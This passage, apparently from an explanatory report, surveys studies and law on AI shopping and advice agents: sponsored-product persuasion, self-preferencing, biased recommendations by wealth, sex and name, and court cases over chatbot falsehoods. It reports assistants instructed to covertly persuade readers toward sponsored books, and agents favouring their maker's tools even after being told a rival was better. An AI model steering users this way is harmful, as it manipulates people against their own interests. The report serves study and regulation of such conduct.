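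*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people chose, whereas all the tests above measure what models write. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chat assistant that could search the catalogue. The assistant ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers randomly made one in five books "sponsored", so readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

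When readers used a search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. With a chat assistant that only displayed these books first, 26.8% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the assistant to persuade readers to take a sponsored book, the share rose to 61.2%.

Only 22.3% of the readers in the persuasion group noticed any bias. With a clear warning and a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, and the drop was not statistically significant. When the researchers told the assistant to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but only 14.6% noticed any bias.

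The transcripts suggest that labeling a sponsored book does so little because the label doesn't correct lukewarm descriptions of the other books. The assistants attached doubts and caveats to those books or described them briefly and flatly, and these two habits had the strongest association with the choice of a sponsored book. The assistants rarely invented facts about the sponsored books.

The harm to these readers was probably small. The researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so the sponsored books were no worse on average, and readers in every group were about equally likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers told readers about the persuasion, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points. These readers expected to get the book free, however. People spending their own money on something expensive might be more careful,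 but a real advertiser might persuade them more effectively by matching products to their tastes.

An agent may favour its maker's products without being told to. *The Quiet Bundling*, a newsletter essay, describes tests in which coding agents had to choose an AI company's software toolkit for a task. Claude chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. When the testers told each agent that the rival's toolkit was better, Codex mostly switched, but Claude did not. One innocent explanation is that each model learned its maker's documentation best. A business that relied on the agent's choice would end up with the same supplier whatever the reason for that choice.

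### Unequal treatment of users

In the flight experiments, Wu and colleagues included details such as the user's occupation, from which a model could guess their income. On average, models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to well-off users 64% of the time and to poorer users 49% of the time.

Maier and colleagues told GPT-3.5 how wealthy the user was. Raising that wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most seven. It makes sense not to recommend a $1,200 flight to someone with $500, but a rich traveller doesn't benefit from paying double for a comparable flight.

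*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) tested what salary models would tell a job candidate to aim for, changing only whether the candidate was a man or a woman. Across 6,000 queries, the models advised men to ask for $2,408 more than women on average, and the gap appeared in all six combinations of occupation and age. A second study, with 20,000 queries per model, signalled sex only through names and found the same overall pattern, though the size of the gap varied between models. These were chatbots giving advice, but an agent negotiating a woman's salary could start from the same lower figure.

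*RupeeBias* (2026) covers more characteristics and includes prices. It asked nine models for salaries, pay rises, counter-offers and service prices in the Indian technology sector, with each prompt stating one of 87 facts about the person's identity. Answers to otherwise identical prompts differed by 20.2% on average. That average doesn't show which groups did worse, and it may also include the variation that occurs when a model is asked the same question twice.

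A user's class can limit which options a model recommends. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), the universities that one Mistral model suggested to students from poorer backgrounds scored 41% lower on reputation than those it suggested to richer students. Suggesting a cheaper university may help someone with little money, but a student who qualifies for a scholarship at a better one might never hear about it.

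Studies that use names to signal ethnicity or sex have produced conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, models gave the least favourable advice to people with names associated with Black women, while another, with 750,000 prompts, found that hiring and salary recommendations favoured names associated with white women. Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to compare different ways of signalling the same group, and found that the size and direction of the bias depended on the signal. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their analysis in advance and tested hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Having the model rank applicants instead of rating them affected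 the results about as much as changing the names.

A test's wording can also encourage the bias the test is meant to detect. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), an audit of hiring decisions, includes a prompt that asks for a salary "based on the name only". The researchers treat the answers as a stress test because the prompt invites the model to rely on the name. The evidence for unequal treatment is therefore stronger where the prompt states a person's sex or wealth than where the model has to infer something from a name.

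Agents can also treat people unequally when choosing between them. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) tested several mid-sized open models on 332,044 Indian job advertisements and found that the models favoured men for construction work and women for personal care. Models don't always follow such stereotypes. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), seven models choosing between doctors slightly favoured names that suggested a woman or a member of a minority.

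Most of these audits concern jobs, pay, education or health. They don't show whether a shop's refund agent is stricter with some customers than with others, which is more directly relevant to commercial agents.

### Why a biased choice is hard to spot

Customers can check an agent's claim about a returns period against the shop's terms, but they have nothing similar to check a recommendation against. They do not see the options the agent rejected, and several products may suit the same request, so even an odd choice does not prove bias.

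Asking an agent for its reasons may not reveal bias. In the study of doctors, position and names influenced the models' recommendations, but their explanations never mentioned either. There may also be no advertisement to recognise. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that advertising rules assume a separate item that someone can label, while an assistant can work a commercial preference into its ordinary advice.

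This kind of bias can be detected only over many choices. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a tester who could swap the positions of the two equal televisions from the earlier example would need about 25 purchases to detect Claude Sonnet 4's 77–23 split, and about 270 to detect Gemini 2.5 Flash's weaker 59–41 split. A household buys one television every few years, which is too few to detect the bias. The platform has records of thousands of purchases and can change the order of the products whenever it likes, but outsiders usually can't see those records or change the order.

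The experiments are also limited as evidence about the agents people use. The mock shop had no product pages, and its agents received one generic request instead of a buyer's own preferences. The simulated restaurants and contractors had no past customers who could warn buyers about a bad deal. Many of the models are at least a generation behind those now on sale. A commercial agent also has its operator's instructions and may see only products the operator has filtered, either of which could reduce or increase a model's bias. Wu and colleagues wrote their own instruction to favour sponsors, so their results don't show how many shopping agents have a similar one.

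## Which laws apply when an agent says something false?

A customer has the strongest claim when a company's agent misstates the company's prices or terms, because the ordinary rules on careless statements and misleading sales practices already apply. Claims are weaker when the false statement has less to do with a sale. People who sued over false statements about themselves have had mixed results, and a voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot's answer may have no claim. All the cases so far concern systems that answer questions, not agents that take actions.

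### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the discount by sending a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A link in the same reply led to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied within a week and spent months asking for the money. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

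The dispute led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. The duty of care followed from the relationship between a company and its customer.

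Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another, or to know which part is right. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

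Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars for the difference in fares. With interest and fees, the total came to $812.02. (He seems to have slipped twice in adding up the fares, since his own figures give a difference of $670.88.)

The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. It does not bind other courts, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, which made it easy for the tribunal to find the airline careless. A company with good test records could argue that it took reasonable care and that the customer was unlucky. Still, PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when chatbots invent answers that sound like policy.

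### The Hangzhou ruling

In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled for the company in a case with quite different facts. A user named Liang had asked a general-purpose AI app about a university. The app invented a campus and, Sixth Tone reports, repeated the claim after he objected. It then offered to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in that court. Liang sued the developer, for 9,999 yuan according to City News Service. Neither side appealed the dismissal of his claim.

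The court held that an AI system has no legal capacity, so it cannot make a binding offer, and that its promise did not count as the developer's own. For the false answer itself, Liang had to prove the developer was at fault. The court found no fault because the developer had displayed warnings about the app's limits and taken technical steps to improve accuracy. Gowling WLG, an international law firm, describes Chinese courts as strict on illegal content and transparency but pragmatic on accuracy.

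Differences between the two cases help reconcile the rulings. Air Canada's chatbot was telling a paying customer about the airline's own refunds, so the airline could have checked the answer against its policy. The developer of the Chinese app did not run the university the app described, and could not check every fact about every institution in advance.

The ruling on promises is harder to apply to a business's agent. If a shop lets its agent approve refunds, a customer can reasonably take an approval as the shop's own decision. If a court gave such messages no legal effect, customers could not rely on anything the agent told them.

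### When a false answer is a misleading practice in the EU

Unlike negligence law, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require proof that a business was careless. A practice is misleading if the business gives false information, or presents true information deceptively, about matters such as a product's features, its price or the consumer's rights. The practice must also be likely to lead the average consumer to take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken. Such decisions include buying, paying, keeping a product and exercising a contractual right, so a business can break the rule if its agent misstates a refund deadline and customers are likely to give up valid claims as a result.

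The EU's Court of Justice applied the test strictly in a 2015 case against UPC, a Hungarian cable company. An employee had told one subscriber the wrong end date for a billing period, and the subscriber paid extra as a result. The court held that a single wrong answer to a single customer can be a misleading practice, even if the company did not intend to mislead and the customer could have found the right answer himself. If Moffatt had booked with an airline in the EU, the link to the correct page would probably not have protected the airline.

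Since 2022, EU countries have also had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Few people sue over small sums, so enforcement depends largely on whether an authority or consumer group takes up the case. The UK has a similar ban on unfair practices, and the CMA's guidance applies it to agents.

The test works less well for a consumer's agent. The directive covers conduct connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, and a company whose assistant misdescribes another firm's television may not be promoting that television. A Berlin court took a similarly narrow view in June 2026, when it rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over a search engine's AI summaries. The court reasoned that users understand these as summaries of other people's websites, not as the operator's own commercial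 messages, according to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the German law firm Grunecker.

### Section 5 of the FTC Act

American federal law has a comparable ban in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Under the FTC's policy, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't need to prove intent. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

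An agent that invents a guarantee would seem to meet the test for deception, but the FTC's best-known AI cases concern companies' claims about their AI rather than the AI's statements to users. In 2024, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called a robot lawyer, had never tested whether the service's work matched that of a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming without evidence that the service performed like a human lawyer. The FTC did not have to show that any particular legal advice was wrong.

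Later cases followed the same pattern. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate although a test had put its accuracy at 53%. The same year it sued Air AI, which sold software meant to replace sales and customer service staff, over promises about earnings and refunds. The Texas attorney general settled in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised a very low hallucination rate for its hospital software.

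The FTC came closer to regulating a model's output in its case against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews with no basis in the user's experience. It imposed an order on the company in 2024 but set the order aside in December 2025, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

Cases about advertising are more practical to bring because an advertisement is public and reaches everyone in the same words, while false answers are scattered across private conversations that the company holds. Preferring these cases leaves individual customers poorly protected, because they cannot sue under Section 5 themselves. They have to use state consumer law or claim misrepresentation, as Moffatt did in Canada.

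### False statements about people and companies

Defamation law protects people and companies from false statements that damage their reputation. In the United States, a private person usually has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This standard is hard to apply to AI output because no employee writes or reads the statement before it reaches the user.

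OpenAI won the first major American ruling on AI defamation, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in a Georgia court in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the text as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed warnings and the journalist soon established that the claim was untrue. She also found no proof of negligence or actual malice, and no damages that Walters could recover.

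In a similar case, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over statements by Bard, its earlier chatbot, that allegedly included false accusations of sexual assault. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court rejected Google's early attempt to have the case dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She has not decided that Google is liable.

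Starbuck claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and his evidence includes the chatbot's own statements. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this theory as a way to prove actual malice. Adams called the theory "sensational" but, before the parties had exchanged evidence, would not rule out that the chatbot could examine its own programming. However, if Bard's claims about crimes were made up, its account of how Google designed it may be too. A claimant may do better by notifying the company of the falsehood, which makes it harder for the company to deny knowing about it if the statement appears again.

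Starbuck's similar case against Meta ended without a ruling. He dropped it in 2025 after a settlement in which he agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI.

False statements can also harm companies, and that harm is more directly commercial. LG München I (2026), a judgment by a regional court in Munich, concerns two related publishing companies. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam". For that search, an AI Overview said the business was known for dubious practices. It described subscription traps and name changes, and associated the publishers with unrelated businesses. None of the pages it linked to made that connection, and the first source listed did not mention the publishers at all. A shopping agent that read such a summary would have good reason to avoid the shop.

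Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it should not have to act until it learned of an obvious violation. German courts apply that rule to ordinary search results. The Munich judges refused to extend it because the overview contained new claims in its own wording and structure, and Google alone controlled the algorithms. They added that the publishers would otherwise have no effective protection, since the false statements had never appeared on the linked websites and the publishers could not sue those sites.

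The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awarded no damages because the publishers had sought only an interim injunction. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Google is contesting the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). The Berlin judgment makes the outcome harder to predict, but that case concerned trademarks and competition, and reputation may justify stronger protection.

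### Does Section 230 protect generated text?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, so people usually cannot sue a social network over a user's defamatory post. The protection does not apply if the service is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

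Opponents of immunity for chatbots argue that a model composes new sentences, so its provider helps create them. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, take this view, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Supporters of immunity argue that a model recombines other people's text in response to a user's prompt, and that courts have long protected search engines when they display excerpts.

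The argument for immunity is most plausible when an assistant accurately repeats a false sentence from a page it links to, and weak when the model invents a crime that appears in no source. OpenAI won the Walters case on ordinary defamation grounds, so the court did not decide whether immunity applies.

A court could easily find a shop partly responsible for false statements made by an agent it rents, even if the shop claims that the model provider supplied the words. The shop chose the agent, wrote its instructions and connected it to the shop's own policies.

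### Accuracy under data protection law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Individuals can demand a correction, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Nobody has to show that a false statement damaged anyone's reputation. The rule could therefore help a bank customer if the bank's agent wrongly records a missed payment, even if no one else sees the record.

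The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested the rule with complaints about ChatGPT. In 2024 it complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it could block the information but not correct it. In 2025 it complained on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children, alongside true details about his family. Unlike a bank's database, a model has no separate entry for each person that a developer could correct. Developers can filter outputs or give the model a reliable source to consult, which may stop a particular error without removing its cause.

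The GDPR protects only people. In the Munich case, the court noted that the publishers could not rely on it because they were companies. The GDPR also doesn't cover a false statement about a product, a medicine or a voting deadline, unless the statement relates to an identifiable person.

### False answers that sell nothing and defame nobody

Much of the misinformation that researchers have measured falls outside all these laws. Suppose a general-purpose assistant gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, as some did in tests before the American midterms. The voter has not bought anything because of the answer, so consumer law probably does not apply. The answer damages nobody's reputation and contains no personal data, so defamation and data protection law do not apply either. A negligence claim would also be difficult, since courts do not usually compensate people who lose the chance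 to vote because of a stranger's careless answer. The AI Act's accuracy duty applies to high-risk systems, and a general assistant answering questions is not usually one of them.

Health is a partial exception, because a wrong answer can cause physical injury. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. His case has to overcome the courts' tradition of protecting publishers. In 1991, an American appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. It held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under product liability law, in a case about a newspaper column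 that told readers to leave horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

Unlike a book, which gives every reader the same text, a chatbot may respond to one person's symptoms and tell that person what to do. The argument for a duty of care gets stronger as the answer becomes more like a consultation.

### What the Digital Services Act reaches

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to filling this gap. It regulates online intermediaries, and its heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It became the first generative AI service subject to those duties, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Other AI tools can come under the Act as part of designated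 services. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion for ChatGPT would have been different if it had been built into a social network, as Grok is.

The new duties under the Digital Services Act do not yet apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including those to elections, public security, fundamental rights and users' health, and submit to independent audits. The maximum fine is 6% of global annual revenue.

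Lawyers disagree about how much of ChatGPT the EU's Digital Services Act covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues that a request for the names of local candidates should fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests that the Act could reach such conversations too, because OpenAI must assess risks from the service's "related systems" and the chat function could count as one. The question matters because the 159.1 million EU users OpenAI reports for ChatGPT's search function are only part of its audience there.

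Stan also argues that the Commission had good reason to avoid the label "platform", because platform law shields companies from liability for content that their users upload. But the label may matter less than Stan suggests, because under the DSA that protection depends on whether a company hosts other people's information. The Munich court denied Google the protection for AI Overviews because it considered them Google's own content.

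The DSA does not make a falsehood illegal, even in answers clearly within its scope. OpenAI could assess the risks properly, take reasonable measures and still give some voters the wrong deadline. Users can seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the Act, but they would have to link their loss to a breach of OpenAI's duties, and a wrong answer alone would not prove one. These duties also do not cover most businesses' agents. A shop's refund agent answers customers on the shop's behalf instead of acting as an intermediary for others, and it rarely has close to 45 million users.

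### Why lawmakers do not simply require truth

A general duty to tell the truth would close the gap, but it would conflict with free speech law. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. The judges in the majority accepted bans on falsehoods that cause specific harms, such as fraud and defamation, but rejected the idea that the government may punish a statement just because it is false. Free speech law does not protect misleading advertising, which is one reason the law on sales talk is much stricter than the law on news.

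These principles may not protect a chatbot's output. In a 2025 case about the companion app Character.AI, a federal judge declined, at an early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that courts should hold the companies accountable. But even if a model has no right to speak, its users have a right to receive information, and a law that punished every error would affect them too.

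European law gives governments more room to restrict speech, but it doesn't allow a general ban on falsehood either. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that freedom of expression can cover spreading information strongly suspected to be untrue.

There is also the practical objection that a company liable for every mistake can protect itself by answering less, as Google did when it began to respond to many election questions with only a list of links. This may be an improvement for voting deadlines, which an official page can answer, but it would be a loss for someone who needs the official page explained. A narrower duty is easier to defend, since the US Supreme Court has indicated that states may ban messages intended to mislead people about how to vote. Such a ban would cover a person who used an agent to deceive voters, but not an honest company whose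 model made a mistake.

### Does "AI can make mistakes" protect the company?

A general warning helps the defendant most when the claimant has to prove fault or show that readers took the statement seriously. A warning helped OpenAI in the Walters case, and helped the developer in the Hangzhou case show that it had taken reasonable care.

Google had less success in Munich, where its lawyers argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a false statement is not harmless just because readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The judges added that the overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so a prominent warning might have improved Google's position a little. But a warning would not answer their other objection, that the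 overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

In consumer law, a general warning is unlikely to cancel a specific false statement. The FTC requires disclosures to be clear and conspicuous, and does not accept small print that contradicts the main message. In the EU, the UPC ruling makes it hard for a company to argue that the customer should have checked. Companies may still have to give a warning. Italy's competition authority investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 for failing to tell users clearly enough about hallucinations, and closed the case after the company promised better warnings. In a 2024 report on ChatGPT, the joint task force of EU data protection authorities welcomed warnings about unreliable output but found that they did not satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle.

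The warning also conflicts with the purpose of a business's agent. A shop that installs a refund agent wants customers to act on its answers instead of calling the staff. If the agent tells a customer they have 60 days to return a television when the limit is 30, the customer can't learn the correct limit from a line at the bottom of the screen about possible mistakes. If the customer's own agent asks the question, the customer may never see that line.

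## Which laws apply when an agent's recommendation is biased?

An agent can steer a buyer towards a worse television without saying anything untrue, so rules on false statements often don't help the buyer. Consumer and competition law help more, because they limit how far a company may sell its recommendations or favour its own products. Discrimination law limits how differently a company may treat people. But lawmakers wrote the ranking rules for lists of search results, and most discrimination law for decisions about jobs, credit and housing, so neither is well suited to a shopping agent that picks one product for one customer.

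### Paid placement and ranking criteria in the EU

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive blacklists some practices as unlawful in all circumstances. Since 2022 these have included showing search results without clearly disclosing any advertisements or any payments made specifically to rank a product higher. A regulator does not have to prove that the practice changed anyone's decision.

For unpaid results, a company that lets consumers search among products from different sellers must explain the main criteria behind the ranking and their relative importance. A general description is enough, so the company need not reveal its algorithm or justify a particular result. This duty does not apply to a shop that sells only its own stock.

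The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence a company gives to products, by whatever technical means. An agent that names a single television gives it all the prominence, so a court could reasonably treat the choice as a ranking. The rest of the rule is harder to apply. The explanation of the ranking must be easy to reach from the results page, but a buyer whose agent orders the television by itself never sees that page. The blacklist refers to a *consumer's* search query. When a consumer's agent searches a shop, the buyer learns of a "Sponsored" label only if the agent passes it on.

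In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, the law professor Christoph Busch traces these difficulties to EU consumer law's assumption that a human decides what to buy. The law's disclosure rules allow for the limits of human attention. Agents don't have those limits and could read every disclosure that a person would skip, which might make the rules work better than they do now. But that depends on the agent using what it reads in the buyer's interest, and sometimes the company that built the agent gains from a biased choice.

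The blacklist also has a gap that exists whether or not the agent acts alone. It covers payment for a higher ranking, including a higher commission in return for better placement, but not ordinary fees. Suppose every shop pays an agent's maker 5% of each sale. The maker earns €22.50 on a €450 television and €29.50 on a €590 one, so it benefits when the agent picks the more expensive set, even though no seller has paid for a better position. A regulator could still argue that the maker hid the commercial purpose of its recommendations, which the directive treats as misleading if it is likely to change what consumers decide, but the regulator would have to prove more than it would for a breach of the blacklist.

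### The FTC's endorsement guides

American rules would cover the 5% commission more easily. The FTC's endorsement guides, last revised in 2023, call for disclosure of any connection between an endorser and a seller that might affect the endorsement's credibility and that the audience would not expect. A commission can be such a connection even if it doesn't buy a particular position.

In 2020 LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 to settle FTC allegations that it sold places in rankings it advertised as objective. A company whose agent chose loans based on payments from lenders while claiming to be objective would be open to much the same allegation. It would make little difference that the agent gave one answer instead of a ranking. In letters to search engines in 2013, FTC staff wrote that a voice assistant that reads out a paid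 result should disclose the advertising aloud.

The guides define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. That definition fits a seemingly neutral assistant that earns money from a shop, but it fits poorly when a marketplace's assistant promotes the marketplace's own brand, since the adviser and the advertiser are the same company. If an agent buys without asking, the buyer may receive no message before the sale. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt whether regulators will enforce the guides when agents act without the consumer's direct involvement.

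The guides are also not binding in themselves. They explain how the FTC interprets the ban on deception in Section 5, so the agency would still have to prove a breach of that section, and buyers could not sue under it. Genasci Smith and colleagues suggest that the FTC could instead treat self-preferencing by agents as an unfair practice, as it has done with manipulative website designs. The unfairness test suits hidden steering quite well, because buyers cannot reasonably avoid steering they cannot see, and the FTC counts a small loss as substantial if enough people suffer it. To add up those losses, however, the agency would need the company's records of what its agent recommended and passed over.

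### Whom the ban on self-preferencing binds

A company can usually keep biasing its agent's recommendations if it discloses the bias. But the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) bans a few very large companies from ranking their own products or services above similar ones from other businesses, even if they disclose it. The DMA's definition of ranking includes cases where the user sees only one result, so a company cannot avoid the ban by having its agent give a single answer. Fines can reach 10% of the company's worldwide turnover.

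The ban in the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to "gatekeepers", and only to the services that the European Commission has designated. A company is presumed to qualify if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. By the end of 2025 the Commission had designated seven companies, including Amazon for its marketplace and Alphabet for Google Search, but not OpenAI. The DMA allows the Commission to designate virtual assistants, but it had not yet designated any. An assistant built into Amazon's marketplace could therefore come under the ban as part of the marketplace, while a separate shopping app with the same bias would not.

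The DMA's ban on self-preferencing also covers only the gatekeeper's own products. It does not apply when a gatekeeper favours an unrelated seller in return for commission, although the DMA does require gatekeepers to rank on fair and non-discriminatory terms. The Commission can also fine a dominant company for self-preferencing under European competition law, but the process is slow. It began investigating how Google treated rival shopping comparison services in 2010 and fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024.

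Amazon's "Buy Box" is the closest precedent for an agent that makes one choice. When several sellers offer the same product, the Buy Box shows the one offer Amazon has picked, and most shoppers accept it. In 2022 Amazon promised the Commission that it would treat all sellers equally when choosing that offer, and would display a second one if it differed enough in price or delivery. A second offer lets shoppers compare the two, but only if an agent hasn't already bought one for them.

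### Amazon's shopping agents

Amazon introduced "Buy for Me" and "Alexa for Shopping" in the United States, where the DMA does not apply and no general law bans self-preferencing. The FTC sued Amazon under competition law in 2023, before either agent was introduced, alleging among other things that it biased its search results towards its own products.

Amazon's legal duty to disclose depends on why its agent recommended a product. If a brand paid for the recommendation, the FTC would expect Amazon to say so, just as Amazon labels sponsored listings in search results. If the agent favoured products with a higher profit margin, American law would probably not require disclosure, because shoppers expect a shop to promote the products it earns most from. In either case, EU law would require Amazon to describe its ranking criteria in general terms.

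Shoppers may expect more of an assistant that makes personal recommendations. Genasci Smith and colleagues criticise Amazon for not saying how its agent weighs products, but present no measurements showing that either agent steers people.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI made more specific promises in January 2026, when it announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers, prevent them from influencing the answers, and not show users' conversations to advertisers. It also ruled out advertisements near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. OpenAI argued that advertising would let more people use ChatGPT without paying.

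Labeling paid placements and separating them from the agent's answers does much to satisfy the rules on paid placement in both the United States and the EU. Promising independent answers also helps regulators, because a false promise would be a deceptive claim about an AI product, and the FTC already brings cases over such claims. Regulators would find it harder to pursue a company that had made no promise.

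The best-known critic is Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI in February 2026 over the decision. She expected the first advertisements to follow the company's principles but thought the money would create a strong incentive to weaken those principles later. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether the company is keeping its promise. Even if no advertiser influences any individual answer, a company that earns money from advertising has a reason to tune its model to keep people talking to it longer.

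When OpenAI introduced checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on completed sales and said that product results were unsponsored. But when ChatGPT ranked merchants selling the same product, it used factors such as price, availability and whether each merchant had enabled the checkout. OpenAI justified this as more convenient for users. Under the EU blacklist, the dispute would be over whether merchants paid the fee *specifically* for a better ranking, and OpenAI could answer that they paid it for the checkout.

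The Digital Services Act will require OpenAI, from January 2027, to keep a public archive of any advertisements it shows in ChatGPT's search service in the EU. The archive would show who paid for an advertisement, but not whether the advertisement changed the answer next to it. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue more generally that disclosure helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to use it, and who have an acceptable alternative. The experiment with e-book readers supports their argument, since a clear warning and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the assistant's influence on what people chose.

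### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination harms particular groups, whereas steering for profit can harm anyone who asks for advice. Showing a well-paid job to men but not to women is *direct discrimination*. A neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group is *indirect discrimination*, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. For example, a shop's agent might offer payment by instalments only in certain postcodes and so exclude most of a city's ethnic minority residents.

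American lawyers call the comparable claims *disparate treatment*, which requires intent, and *disparate impact*, which does not. In a disparate-impact employment case, the claimant first identifies a practice that disadvantages a group. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, and the claimant can respond that a less harmful practice would have worked as well. This route matters for AI because a model has no motive to prove. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* warns employers that screening tools can be unlawful if they disproportionately harm a protected group, even if nobody intended the bias.

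Some systems discriminate directly because they use characteristics such as sex or language to make decisions. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal considered the case of a lender that had refused a man credit for an online purchase. The lender's software scored him on statistics about people of his sex, age, first language and place of residence, without examining his own finances. He would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal found direct discrimination, prohibited the practice and set a fine of €100,000 if the lender continued.

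### Which decisions the law covers

The same unequal treatment can be unlawful in one kind of decision and lawful in another. The table lists the main characteristics that EU directives and US federal statutes protect. Many European countries and American states have broader protections.

| Decision | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
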